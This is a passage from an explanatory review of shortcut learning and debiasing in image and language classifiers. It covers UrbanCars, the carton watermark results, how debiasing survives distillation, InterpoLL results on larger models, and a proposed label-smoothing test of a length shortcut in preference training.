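A model that stops using one shortcut may switch to another. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images. They are independent given the class, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither does in 0.25%.

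Worst-group accuracy can stay the same when a model switches from one shortcut to another. Suppose a model follows only the background and is right on 95% of ordinary data and 0% of its worst group. If debiasing makes it follow only another object in the image, neither figure changes. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately on images where only the background is unusual and on those where only the other object is. In this example, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% on the first set and fall from 100% to 0% on the second.

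"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that many existing methods reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing it on another. In its ImageNet results, for example, training on images with altered textures, which is meant to reduce only reliance on texture, increased a watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 40 to 52 points. However, the watermark lowered overall accuracy less after this training, so the model's reliance on it didn't increase by every measure.

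This comparison included Group DRO, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, but no method that softens labels specifically on shortcut examples. For text, Meissner and colleagues provide only weak evidence of a switch. Their retrained BERT model lost accuracy on entailments with a negation word, but it lost almost as much on MNLI as a whole (3.4 points), so the loss may have little to do with negation.

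The transfer results for confidence regularization are consistent with the same concern, but they don't show that reliance on another shortcut increased. Showing that would require testing each shortcut separately before and after debiasing.

### Does debiasing survive distillation?

Confidence regularization and LTGR train a student on a teacher's outputs, so their effect depends on what the student learns from those outputs. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested eight debiasing methods with models of five sizes on MNLI, Quora Question Pairs, Waterbirds and CelebA. Their BERT models have between two and 24 layers. For each method, they compared a teacher, a student trained on its outputs and a model of the student's size trained without a teacher.

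On average, students were 5.1 points less accurate than their teachers on in-distribution data and 7.3 points less accurate on out-of-distribution data. Cheng and colleagues also report that the gap between the two accuracies differed by 12.7 points between students and teachers. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, because the difference could be at most about 12.4 points if all three averages cover the same models.

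Smaller models usually do worse anyway, so the comparison with students trained without a teacher is more informative. Distillation raised in-distribution accuracy but hardly changed out-of-distribution accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that teachers still rely on some shortcuts and pass this reliance on to their students.

With ordinary training and the smallest student, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Debiasing transferred best from teacher to student when the two were similar in size.

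None of the eight methods changes the training labels, so these results bear on confidence regularization only indirectly. Confidence regularization uses the most favourable arrangement, with a teacher and student of the same size, and it changes the teacher's outputs before the student is trained on them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, distilled models tended to be more confident than models trained without a teacher, whereas confidence regularization is designed to lower confidence. Self-distillation alone also improved HANS accuracy in Utama and colleagues' ablation, so distillation can help on its own.

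A debiased model compressed into a much smaller one might keep most of its ordinary accuracy but lose more of its robustness. Adding better training data helped most, reducing the out-of-distribution gap between the large teacher models and their smaller students from 7.3 to 5.4 points. Distilling in several small steps reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student with some of the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

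### Evidence on larger models

Larger models rely less on the overlap shortcut, but size alone doesn't remove it. Korakakis and colleagues trained several larger models on the same tasks, with and without InterpoLL. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Parameters | HANS, ordinary | HANS, InterpoLL | PAWS, ordinary | PAWS, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 59.4 |
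| GPT2-large | 750 million | 70.8 | 77.4 | 47.5 | 59.6 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9 | 84.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |

Going from T5-large to T5-3B added only about one point on each challenge set with ordinary training, while InterpoLL added 5 to 14 points to either model. The experiments are from 2025, but the models are from 2018 to 2020 and are far smaller than current large language models. Korakakis and colleagues didn't test confidence regularization on them.

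In the watermark experiment, image models with more training data were also less affected, but all of them still relied on the shortcut to some extent. A version of CLIP trained on two billion images lost only 3.6 points of overall accuracy, but it classified cartons 16 points more accurately with the watermark. Its training data also contain cartons with watermarks, so more data from the same source can add more examples of the same shortcut.

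*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race in ten large language models. Reducing one kind of stereotype often affected the others and could make them worse. This is a loose parallel to the problem of several shortcuts, because the methods included changes to prompts and internal activations but not to training labels, and a stereotype isn't the same as a shortcut in an inference dataset.

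These studies don't test whether current large language models still use the overlap and negation shortcuts, or whether label smoothing during fine-tuning makes them rely on shortcuts less. Other research may have addressed both questions. The methods can be applied to these models, because a language model fine-tuned on MNLI can produce a probability for each label word, and researchers can soften the target probabilities as they do for BERT.

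Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers, would need a different test. If people usually chose the longer answer, length could become a shortcut. Researchers could soften the labels of pairs where the longer answer won, then add irrelevant text to some answers and see whether the model still preferred the padded versions. If it did, but by a smaller margin, the softer labels would have lowered its confidence without removing the shortcut.
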